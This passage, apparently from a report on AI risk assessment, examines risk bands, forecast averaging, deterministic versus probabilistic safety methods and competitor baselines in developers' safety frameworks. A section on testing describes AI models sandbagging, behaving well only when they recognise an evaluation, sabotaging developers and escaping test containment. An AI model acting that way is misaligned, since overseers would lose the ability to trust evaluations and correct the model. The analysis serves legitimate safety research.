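| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
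| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A ninth likelihood level covers events that are impossible or rarer than one in a trillion. None of the levels covers a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction, which amounts to eight expected deaths.

Each likelihood limit is ten times the one below it, but the gaps between severity limits widen as the harm increases, from a factor of about 20 to about 140. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this spacing because they expect damage from AI to spread through connected parts of society. The severity levels also have limits for financial losses, lost jobs and other harms, so assessors can rate a scenario in which nobody dies.

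Assessors need to check the published limits before using them. Leaving 12 million people unemployed for a year is rated "devastating", but leaving 15,000 unemployed for a year is rated "extreme", one level worse. The money limits mostly follow a rate of $10 million per death, but the fourth is $40 billion where that rate would give $400 billion. These look like misprints. Some of the everyday examples for judging likelihood are also in the wrong band. The table lists a straight flush in poker under 0.01% to 0.1% and four of a kind under 0.001% to 0.01%, but their odds are about 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 4,200 respectively, so the two should be swapped.

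### One scenario through the scheme

Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to break a scenario's likelihood into steps, and give a simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if it is misused)

In an invented example, assessors consider whether someone will use a new model to shut down a regional power grid in the year after its release. They think there is a 20% chance that the model can find and exploit the necessary flaws. If it can, they give a 5% chance that someone gets past its safeguards and uses it for such an attack. If that happens, they give a 3% chance of an outage that kills about 2,000 people. The product is

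0.20 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

This falls in the band from 0.01% to 0.1%, and 2,000 deaths fall in the severity level that starts at 700. The risk level is 4.

The assessors also record the steps, their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. For instance, if testers imitating attackers got past the model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessors could consider how closely the test resembled a real attack and then use the result as partial evidence for the 5% estimate. A reviewer who thinks the test was too easy can then challenge that step.

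If several people assess the system, each makes an independent estimate, and they compare their reasons where they differ widely. The workbook then keeps the highest remaining estimate. It also reports the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues want to prevent underestimation and keep the worst risks visible, but both rules push the result upward. If each of five assessors independently had a 20% chance of choosing a band that is too high, at least one would do so 67% of the time. The workbook also lists how many scenarios fall in each cell, so a reader can distinguish a system with one scenario at level 7 from one with ten.

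The scheme correctly ranks a pandemic with 8.1 million expected deaths (level 8) above an accident with 132 (level 7), whereas the three-by-three grid ranked the accident higher. But the single risk level can still put two risks in the wrong order. A 0.09% chance of 400 million deaths, or 360,000 expected deaths, gets a 6, while an 11% chance of 800 deaths, or 88 expected deaths, gets a 7. Readers can avoid this mistake if they see the two bands as well as the risk level.

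Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the levels may not be perfectly reproducible. Their workbook was still in early user testing when they published, and they left the consistency of assessments to future studies.

### Tiers that trigger safeguards

In *Risk Tiers*, a June 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues propose a way to connect a risk's band to what should be done about it. They define risk tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards and responses will apply to systems at each level of risk. Their example has four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. They would use numeric tiers for risks that people can model, such as cyberattacks, and scenarios for the rest.

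Caputo and colleagues illustrate the cut-offs with two kinds of harm.

| Harm | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively insignificant | 85% chance | 95% chance |
| Serious | 1% chance | 5% chance |

These figures are only examples, but they are hard to reconcile with a definition based on expected harm. Under that definition, the figures imply that a 5% chance of the serious harm is worse than an 85% chance of the insignificant one, so the serious harm must be more than 17 times as bad. They also imply that a 95% chance of the insignificant harm is worse than a 1% chance of the serious one, so the serious harm must be less than 95 times as bad. A $50,000 theft could be within that range compared with a $1,000 theft, but a pandemic is more than 95 times as bad as a minor injury.

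The tiers are also too narrow for rough estimates. For serious harms, the risky and dangerous tiers both lie between 1% and 5%. If an estimate of 2% is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, a range that covers all four tiers. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers, with larger buffers where measurement is less reliable and in the higher tiers. With a tenfold buffer, a developer would have to estimate the chance of a serious harm at below 0.5% before claiming that it is below 5%.

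Safeguards can be attached to risk tiers in two ways. Under a risk budget, the developer chooses any combination of safeguards that brings the system down to an acceptable tier, and an auditor could check the result. Alternatively, a regulator requires particular safeguards for each tier, such as protection against model theft, whatever they cost. A budget lets developers look for cheaper safeguards, but a required list may be better if the regulator doesn't trust developers to weigh cost against risk, or if nobody can yet measure how well the safeguards work.

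A risk budget doesn't work well if the developer records only the bands. The memo gives a hypothetical safeguard that cuts harmful use by 10% and costs $500,000. A developer that starts with a risk of 0.05% could buy ten of these for $5 million and reduce the risk by about 65%, to 0.017%, but would stay in the band from 0.01% to 0.1%. Another developer that starts at 0.102% could move down a band with a single safeguard, even though the first developer would remove more than three times as much risk. Bands alone can be enough for a regulator that requires a set list of safeguards for each band, since it only needs to know which list applies.

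Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify a system before training, based on the planned computing power, data and design, and again during and after training. They also want it reclassified after release if, for example, someone discovers a new way around the safeguards. They say a system should not be released if its risk stays above the acceptable level whatever the developer does.

### How bands go wrong

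Risk bands can separate nearly identical estimates. If one band ends at 0.1%, assessors who estimate 0.09% and 0.11% choose different bands despite having no real disagreement, while 0.11% and 0.9% share a band. If costly safeguards begin at 0.1%, a developer has a reason to settle on 0.09%. The choice of period can also change the band. A 3% yearly chance falls in the 1% to 10% band, but over five years it comes to about 14%, which is in the next band up.

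Combining bands loses more information. The three steps of the power-grid example fall in the bands 10% to 100%, 1% to 10%, and 1% to 10%. If the assessors had kept only those bands, the product could have been 0.0013% (from steps of 11%, 1.1% and 1.1%) or 0.73% (from steps of 90%, 9% and 9%). These products differ by a factor of about 550, and the scenario's risk level could be 3, 4 or 5. Each extra step can widen the possible range tenfold, so an assessor who breaks a scenario into ten steps and keeps only the bands knows almost nothing about the overall probability.

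The assessors may also choose the wrong bands. If all three steps in the example are really one band lower, at 2%, 0.5% and 0.3%, the overall chance is 0.00003%, a thousandth of their estimate, and the risk level falls from 4 to 1. Suppose each step is equally likely to be right, one band too high or one band too low, and the errors are independent. All three steps then err in the same direction, producing a thousandfold error, about 7% of the time. The total is within one band of the truth about 70% of the time. Large errors are more likely if the errors in the steps are correlated.

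### Overlaps, pairs and ranges

One remedy is to let neighboring bands overlap. If the bands on either side of 0.1% both include 0.05% to 0.2%, the colleagues who estimated 0.09% and 0.11% can agree that the risk is in both. The organization still has to decide which safeguards apply there. If it always applies the stricter ones, it has only moved the limit to 0.05%. Overlaps are more useful for reassessments. A system could move up a tier only after its estimate passes 0.2%, and back down only after it falls below 0.05%, so small revisions would not switch the safeguards on and off.

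Assessors can also report two adjacent bands, which suits an estimate that is right to within a factor of about three. An estimate of 0.1%, for example, would mean roughly 0.03% to 0.3%, which covers part of two bands. But an order-of-magnitude estimate is right only to within about a factor of ten. The power-grid estimate of 0.03% would then range from 0.003% to 0.3% and overlap three bands, so putting it in a single tenfold band slightly overstates its precision.

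Wisakanto and colleagues argue that moderately broad bands spare assessors the laborious work of stating their uncertainty for each estimate. But this treats every estimate as equally uncertain. An assessor may know from hundreds of tests how often a safety filter fails, and have almost no idea how many people want to attack a power grid.

It is better to keep the number and its range for every step, combine those, and use bands only to report the total. This adds little work, since the scheme already requires assessors to write down their reasoning for each step. It also lets a reader see that 0.09% is close to a limit.

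### Which average to use

An assessor sometimes has to combine estimates that span several bands into one number. Suppose she has four estimates of the chance of a disaster: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their arithmetic mean is about 2.8%, and their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is about 0.3%. A developer whose break-even probability is 0.4% would delay its model if it used the arithmetic mean and release it if it used the geometric mean.

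The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the four figures is true and the assessor finds them equally likely. Over many such cases, the arithmetic mean matches the number of disasters that would happen, as it did for the forecaster who thought the risk was either 0.01% or 10%. The geometric mean would predict about a ninth as many.

The geometric mean makes more sense than the arithmetic mean if forecasters with similar evidence are estimating the same quantity and tend to miss by a factor, not by a fixed amount. If the true chance is 0.3%, and one forecaster says 0.03% and another says 3%, both are off by a factor of ten. The geometric mean of their answers is 0.3%, while the arithmetic mean is about 1.5% because the high answer dominates it.

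Forecasters usually take the geometric mean of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, because taking it of probabilities can give inconsistent answers. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of their chances that it won't happen is also about 10%, but the two results should add up to 100%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 99 to 1, and the geometric mean of those is even odds, or 50%. For small probabilities the two methods give nearly the same result, and the four estimates above still give about 0.3%.

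A pooled forecast is still uncertain. If the assessor thinks the pooled 0.3% is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low, her own probability is the arithmetic mean of 0.3%, 0.03% and 3%, or about 1.1%. That is above the break-even point, although the pooled figure is below it.

The two averages are also sensitive to different errors. If the lowest of the four forecasters changes her answer from 0.01% to 0.00001%, the geometric mean falls from 0.3% to 0.06%, but the arithmetic mean stays at 2.8%. If the highest forecaster changes his answer from 10% to 50%, the arithmetic mean rises to 12.8%, but the geometric mean rises only to about 0.5%.

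### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates's estimate of a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI depends on this choice. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about six steps that would all have to occur after human-level AI was invented, such as the AI gaining enough power to disempower almost everyone. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers.

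A low answer has a large effect on a product of probabilities because high answers can't make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. The same survey produced very different totals, with about half of the artificial forecasts below 3% and about 5% of them at 50% or higher.

| Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average of respondents' direct estimates of the total | 23.2% |
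| Product of the average answers to the six steps | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 artificial forecasts | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, respondents' own products | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, the 5,000 artificial forecasts | 1.6% |

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no aliens, and explains it with an example from the writer Scott Alexander. In the example, God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilizations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that no aliens exist, so the average is a poor guide to what people will see.

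Readers objected that the example doesn't carry over to probabilities. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%, and that average isn't misleading. Since Bates describes the artificial forecasts as worlds we might live in, the arithmetic mean of 9.7% is the right summary. The geometric mean would be easier to defend if the forecasts were the views of 5,000 people, but nobody held most of those combinations of answers.

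Even the 9.7% depends on choosing each step's answer independently. If respondents who gave a low answer to one step also tended to give low answers to others, multiplying each respondent's own answers together and taking the arithmetic mean of the products would give a higher figure. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated, and that the essay uses only one model, in which catastrophe requires all six steps. Any other routes to catastrophe would raise the total.

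The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to how extreme answers are handled. Bates had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% to calculate the odds, so someone who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%. When Bates later excluded outliers at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

Bates's main advice holds whichever average is right. An assessor with widely spread estimates should show the whole range and say whether it reflects different people's opinions or different possibilities, because the spread affects what to do next. Suppose the chance of the $1 trillion loss is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. At the arithmetic mean, the $2 billion delay that halves the risk prevents about $13.9 billion in expected harm, so the developer should delay. But if the true chance were 0.01% or 0.1%, the delay would cost more than the harm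 it prevents. A study that revealed the true chance in time would let the developer skip the delay in those two cases, so the study is worth up to about $860 million.

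## Deterministic and probabilistic approaches to safety

A developer whose estimates of the probability of a disaster range from 0.01% to 10% may never learn which one is right. Engineers in older industries often work without such an estimate by assuming the accident will happen and designing the system to survive it.

### Two ways to show that a system is safe

Deterministic safety analysis means showing that a system withstands a fixed list of assumed accidents, without estimating how often they occur. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how reactor engineers do this. They might assume that a cooling pipe breaks when the plant is in its worst operating state, that the operators react late, and that the most important piece of safety equipment fails too. They then work out from physical laws or tests whether the fuel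 stays below a fixed temperature. The answer is yes or no, and the gap between the temperature they find and the limit is the safety margin. Regulators also want several independent barriers, so that if one fails another still holds, a principle called defense in depth.

In a probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in WASH-1400, analysts try to estimate the frequency and harm of every credible accident sequence, sometimes thousands of them, using realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions. This produces a risk profile, such as the yearly chance of a meltdown, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

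The two methods can give opposite verdicts on the same design. Suppose the two pumps in the cooling system each fail once in 100 starts and share a power supply that fails once in 1,000. An engineer doing a deterministic analysis assumes that a pipe breaks and the power supply fails. Both pumps stop, so the design needs a second supply, however rarely the first one fails. An analyst doing a probabilistic assessment multiplies the frequency of pipe breaks, say once in 10,000 years, by the chance that the cooling system then fails, about 1 in 900, and finds that the fuel overheats about once in 9 million years. A regulator whose limit is once in a million years would accept the design as it is.

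Now suppose the engineer adds the second supply, but once in 1,000 starts both pumps fail because technicians made the same mistake on each. The design passes a deterministic test that considers one equipment failure at a time. If the probabilistic analyst has thought of the technicians' mistake, she finds that the fuel overheats about once in 9 million years, compared with about once in 83 million years without the mistake.

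Whether an assessment is deterministic has nothing to do with whether it uses numbers.

| | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| **In numbers** | With a pipe broken and one pump out of action, the fuel stays 100°C below its limit | Failures that prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours |
| **In words** | "No single failure shall cause loss of life" | The probability of a pipe rupture is "extremely low" |

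The temperature margin is an invented example. Ziosi and colleagues give the rule about single failures as a sample safety goal, and Murray and colleagues cite the aviation limit. The last phrase comes from the US design criteria for reactors, *10 CFR 50 App A*. Someone who distrusts probabilities can still use numbers, because Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to extinction forecasts don't apply to a calculated temperature. An assessor who writes "unlikely" instead of 1% is still making a judgment about probability.

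### Deterministic rules in frontier AI

AI developers rarely use the word "deterministic", but several of their safety practices are deterministic in form. One is to argue that a model lacks an ability that an attack requires. Touzet and colleagues cite a template for such an argument about cyberattacks, which breaks the claim into scenarios with particular attackers and targets. If the model really can't help with a necessary step, the number of criminals who try to use it doesn't matter. The safety margin is the distance between the model's test results and the capability threshold. However, nobody has measured how much protection a margin of ten points on a hacking benchmark provides, whereas engineers know what a 100°C margin means for reactor fuel.

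Another deterministic rule is that a developer must add certain safeguards once its model crosses a capability threshold. It must add them even if it thinks almost no one would misuse the model, much as US regulators require a containment building around a reactor no matter how unlikely the operators are to need it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares the developers' thresholds to safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliable a safety function must be. The comparison is loose, because integrity levels come with target failure rates, while AI companies mostly list the safeguards without saying how often they may fail.

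The strictest form is the red line, an outright prohibition. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable whatever anyone does to manage them. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a nerve-agent attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. An expected-harm limit of ten deaths a year would allow the model, but a red line against helping novices make nerve agents would forbid it, even if doctors could use the same model to save thousands of lives. The red line would also not cover a medical chatbot whose bad advice kills 200 people a year.

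Red lines are hard to write down because no one can list every dangerous answer in every wording. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that developers mostly define them case by case, such as by forbidding instructions for a particular drug. Developers then add new rules after someone finds a new kind of dangerous output. The paper proposes drawing red lines around the patterns of reasoning that produce such outputs. That would shorten the list, but testers can read a model's answers far more easily than they can establish how it reasons.

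### The probability judgment hidden in a list

Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines deterministic regulations as those whose methods do not consider the probability of an event. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995), however, the NRC acknowledged that its deterministic approach "contains implied elements of probability". For example, its list of accidents left out reactor vessel rupture because regulators considered it too improbable. The design criteria also let engineers ignore some effects of a broken pipe, such as the pipe whipping about, if they can show that a break is extremely unlikely.

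People who draw up a list of dangers to guard against judge the probabilities once, usually in words, and those who later use the list may not know about these judgments. Someone who reads that a nuclear plant survives every design-basis accident can't tell which accidents were left off the list, or whether its writers put their chance at one in a thousand or one in a billion. A list can also omit a danger that its writers don't understand, as Anthropic's did when it left out highly persuasive AI.

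Some omissions in the nuclear lists were serious. According to a paper by four nuclear safety experts, attached to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), regulators missed significant accident sequences until analysts began probabilistic assessments. In one, high-pressure water from the reactor bursts into a connected system built for lower pressure. Regulators had examined the plant's systems separately, and nobody had looked at how they interacted.

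Probabilistic assessment also depends on a list of possible failures, though a longer one. Jackson and colleagues write that the classical method assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system will fail, which fits language models poorly because people use them for almost anything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* likewise says many quantitative methods are likely to work poorly for frontier AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that not every method of risk analysis will suit every developer. Probabilistic assessment still has an advantage over a list of design-basis accidents, because analysts can include an accident they think is very improbable and assign it a low probability that critics can dispute.

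### What a margin protects against

The argument for deterministic rules is that probability estimates can be very wrong. General Electric's estimate of the odds of one reactor failure was at least 40 billion times lower than those of independent experts. In the pump example, if pipes actually break once a century instead of once in 10,000 years, the fuel overheats about once in 90,000 years, far more often than the regulator's limit of once in a million. The engineer's calculation of the fuel temperature doesn't change, because she had already assumed a broken pipe.

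The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, considered whether a reactor with a low enough estimated risk could do without a containment building. Its letter uses limits of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and one large, early release of radiation per 100,000. The committee accepted that a reactor might conceivably meet the release limit without containment. A designer could claim this after calculating, for instance, that core damage would happen once in a million years. Regulators who require containment regardless don't need to know whether that figure is right. If it were a hundred times too optimistic, a plant without containment could release radiation once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the limit allows.

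But the committee had written largely to complain about such insistence. Officials had made "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to defense in depth to avoid changes that risk analysis supported, including new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes. A regulator who keeps asking "what if this barrier fails?" can always require another barrier, because the question includes no standard for how many are enough.

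The attached paper proposes a compromise. Regulators would still require a balance between preventing accidents and limiting their damage, but would use probabilities for more detailed decisions. Where the probability estimates are poor, they would return to fixed rules. The committee gives fires as an example. Analysts had to guess what share of fires would be large enough to damage important cables, and their models left out smoke entirely. The committee therefore suggested strict inspections in critical places and barriers against smoke, whatever the calculated risk.

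The protection that multiple safeguards provide depends on how independently they fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that developers need several layers of protection because no single technique guarantees enough safety, and examines whether the layers could fail together. If an AI system has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If a single cause defeats all of them in 2% of cases, they fail together about 2.1% of the time, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change that.

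### A system that behaves differently when tested

Engineers can trust a test of a pipe partly because the pipe can't detect it, but an AI model might be able to tell that it is being tested. Some models could perform below their ability on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only when they recognize an evaluation. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk models may produce less useful estimates if sandbagging becomes routine.

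Sandbagging would defeat an inability argument. The developer would conclude that the model can't help with an attack when it can. A wide margin would give no protection, because the developer measures the margin with the same tests.

A probabilistic assessor can at least include the possibility in her estimate. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's work, and the developer runs a test that catches 99% of saboteurs and never accuses a harmless model. If the model passes, her estimate falls to

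(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose half of all saboteurs would recognize the test and behave well. A saboteur then passes 50.5% of the time, and the estimate after a clean result is

(0.10 × 0.505) / (0.10 × 0.505 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

The estimate is now almost 50 times as high, and repeating the same test can't bring it much below 5.3%, because the saboteurs that recognize the test will pass every time. The developer should therefore look for a test that the model can't recognize instead of repeating this one. But the assumption that half of saboteurs would recognize the test is a guess. If only 5% would, the estimate is about 0.7%, and the assessor can't tell from the clean result which guess is better.

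Deterministic analysts have a better response to a deceptive model than an inability argument. They can add the model to their list of accidents, assume that it will act against its developer, and check whether barriers outside it, such as a lack of internet access, narrow permissions and human approval of important actions, would stop it. They then don't need to estimate how likely the model is to be hostile. They still have to know what it can do, because a barrier that stops a mediocre hacker may not stop an excellent one, and a sandbagging model hides how capable it is. The barriers can also be faulty, as they were in 2026 when test environments failed to contain AI agents. An analyst who followed the reactor engineers would therefore assume both that the model is hostile and that one of the barriers was set up incorrectly.

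### The proposal to combine them

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, reviewed five industries and found that each uses some mixture of the two approaches.

| Industry | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive listed accidents plus a further equipment failure | Yearly frequency of core damage and of radiation releases |
| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity |
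| Finance | Regulators test banks against fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession | The loss that a bank should exceed on only 5% of days |
| Cybersecurity | Scores for the severity of software flaws largely ignore the chance of an attack | Simulated yearly losses in dollars |
| Submarines | Engineers must prove with tests and records that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Occasional estimates for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

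The US Navy's submarine program takes the strictest deterministic approach. Its inspectors want measurements, test results and records of where the materials came from. The program doesn't accept probability estimates as grounds for certifying a boat, because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues propose a similar mixture for advanced AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof of safety against them. For other risks, developers would build scenarios and estimate likelihood and harm. In one version, a regulator would compare these estimates with preset limits before allowing a system onto the market. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to choose the limits and the balance between the two approaches.

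Their survey supports the mixture better than it supports the demand for zero. The takeoff rule covers the loss of an engine, but an aircraft can still crash in other ways. The NRC's list left out a ruptured reactor vessel. Even the submarine program promises only "maximum reasonable assurance". In cybersecurity, a severity score guarantees nothing, and a bank that passes a stress test could still fail in a worse recession. The stricter industries do have some requirements that a company can't avoid by calculating a low probability. Governments could adopt such requirements for AI without claiming to have made any catastrophe impossible.

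### Whether any guarantee is available

Touzet and colleagues concede that deterministic guarantees are currently unavailable for advanced AI. People use these models for so many purposes that no one can list every possible accident. Models sometimes find ways around their rules, so even a well-defined limit may not hold. Nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it. The way developers make the models underlies all these problems. They fit billions of numbers to data and have no blueprint of the result, whereas engineers design a reactor from known physical laws.

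They therefore call for urgent research into provably safe AI systems and into interpretability, the study of how existing models work inside. They add in a footnote that harms severe enough to need a safety guarantee will probably become possible at about the time models become too capable or too deceptive to evaluate properly.

For now, a developer that promises its model will never give out nerve-agent instructions can check that promise only by measuring how often attempts to get them succeed. Suppose testers try 30,000 times and never succeed. If the attempts are independent, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 10,000. With 100,000 real attempts a year, that would still allow up to ten successes on average. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their success rate could be higher than the testers'.

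Firmer guarantees exist for things outside the model. A computer with no network connection can't send a message over the internet, whatever the model running on it outputs. Mathematicians can have a separate program check an AI's proof line by line, and if that program is correct, it won't accept an invalid proof. A company can also rule out public misuse of a model by not releasing it, unless someone steals it. These guarantees are narrow, since an employee could still carry out a harmful suggestion from the disconnected computer.

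Red lines are easiest to enforce when they govern what people do, as weapons treaties do by forbidding states to make or use certain things. A ban on releasing any model that can help make a nerve agent is harder to enforce, because officials have to test the model and it could pass by deliberately underperforming. A ban on training any model with more than a stated amount of computing power requires no test of the model. But it would also block some harmless models and allow some dangerous smaller ones, and governments would have to judge how likely each kind is when they choose the amount.

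## Absolute estimates and comparative estimates

An absolute estimate gives the size of a risk, such as $40 million in expected damage a year. A comparative estimate gives the risk of one option relative to another, such as half as much with a filter as without it. A government choosing between two limits on computing power may only need to know which would leave less risk, and it can sometimes learn that even if nobody trusts the estimate of the total risk.

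### Why errors cancel

Suppose a developer is considering a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer guesses that criminals will use its model in 1,000 attempts a year, 4% will succeed, and each success will cost the victim $1 million. The expected damage is then $40 million a year. The guesses for the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be ten times too high or too low. If those two errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of 10^√2, or about 26, and could be anywhere from $1.5 million to $1 billion.

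Tests then show that the filter cuts the success rate to 2%. The risk with the filter, divided by the risk without it, is

(attempts × 2% × harm) / (attempts × 4% × harm) = 2% / 4% = ½

The two unknown factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The filter halves the risk whether criminals make 100 attempts a year or 10,000.

Even the success rates don't have to be right. If the testers are better hackers than most criminals and succeed twice as often, the true rates are 2% and 1%, and the ratio is still one half. The ratio suffers only from errors that affect one measurement more than the other. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that each rate is within a factor of three of the truth, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The ratio is then uncertain by a factor of

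3^√(2(1 − ρ))

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, so the filter leaves between 31% and 82% of the risk. With no correlation, the factor is about 4.7, and the developer can't be sure that the filter helps. Correlated errors make a ratio more certain, although they made the product of six factors much less certain. A developer should therefore use the same testers, tasks and time limits with the filter on and off.

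### When attackers respond

Attempts and harm cancel only if they are the same under both options. The number of attempts may differ, because some attackers would give up on a model with a good filter. If attempts fell from 1,000 to 600, expected damage would be $12 million, or 30% of the original, and the simple ratio would understate the benefit.

Other responses make the ratio too optimistic. A terrorist who needs only one success can keep trying. Over 200 independent attempts, his chance of succeeding at least once is above 99.9% at a 4% success rate per attempt and 98% at a 2% rate, so halving the rate barely reduces the risk.

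Criminals can also change tools or targets. The filter in the example stops 20 of 40 successful attacks a year. If 15 of those 20 happen anyway with another company's model, the developer has halved the damage done with its own product but reduced total successful attacks by only 12.5%. If the filter mainly recognizes attacks on hospitals, criminals may turn to water companies. If each success there costs $3 million, 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate cause $60 million in damage, which is more than without the filter.

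Ratios alone also aren't enough to rank safeguards against different dangers. One filter might halve the risk of ransomware and another might halve the risk of a poison attack, but which filter is more useful depends on which risk is larger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, which is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

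### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds over a stated baseline. Assessors usually express it as a difference, which excludes harm that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues think it is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime. Using it makes little difference for a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, because the risk without AI is zero.

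The number of attacks a company could attribute to releasing a new model depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose there would be 160 successful attacks a year after the release. These invented figures show how many of the 160 the company could attribute to it.

| Baseline | Attacks a year under the baseline | Attacks the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 60 |
| Only the AI models of 2023 | 110 | 50 |
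| Competitors' current models | 140 | 20 |
| All current models, including the company's own | 150 | 10 |

All four differences are correct, but a company that wanted to look safe would publish the last one. It could also include in the baseline models that it expects competitors to release soon, which might reduce the estimated added risk to almost nothing. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

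Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use several different baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Two companies that both report a "small" marginal risk may therefore mean very different amounts. Naming the baseline removes that ambiguity. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model can replace the rare experts whom a team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon, and says that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

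### Comparing with competitors

The most contentious baseline is a competitor's model. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 13 safety frameworks that AI organizations had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Such a clause could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

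Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards because the extra risk from its own models would be "small", but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* set more conditions. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that another developer's system was dangerous and lacked comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. Microsoft said only that it considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

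Under Meta's test, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the other could still enable it. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker is employed at five asbestos mines over his career, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that its failure to protect him made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

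The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can use another model. This can be true, as it was for the 15 attacks that moved to another company's model. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company must establish several things before relying on this argument, including that the other model is as dangerous as its own and that the other company's safeguards are weaker. Both can be hard to establish. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model, and companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

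Criminals would then have to know about the weaker model and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models together would have to be no more useful than either alone. Williams and colleagues question whether criminals would know about the weaker model or could switch easily, and they think combining models would probably help attackers. The argument is weaker still for harms that don't involve an attacker. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to such advice. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

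OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer doesn't fully prevent safeguards from declining. If the least careful company removes most of its safeguards, its competitors can lower theirs to just above that level. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", and note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

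Anthropic has since made its commitments depend more on other companies. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In Version 3.4, dated July 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to do this regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

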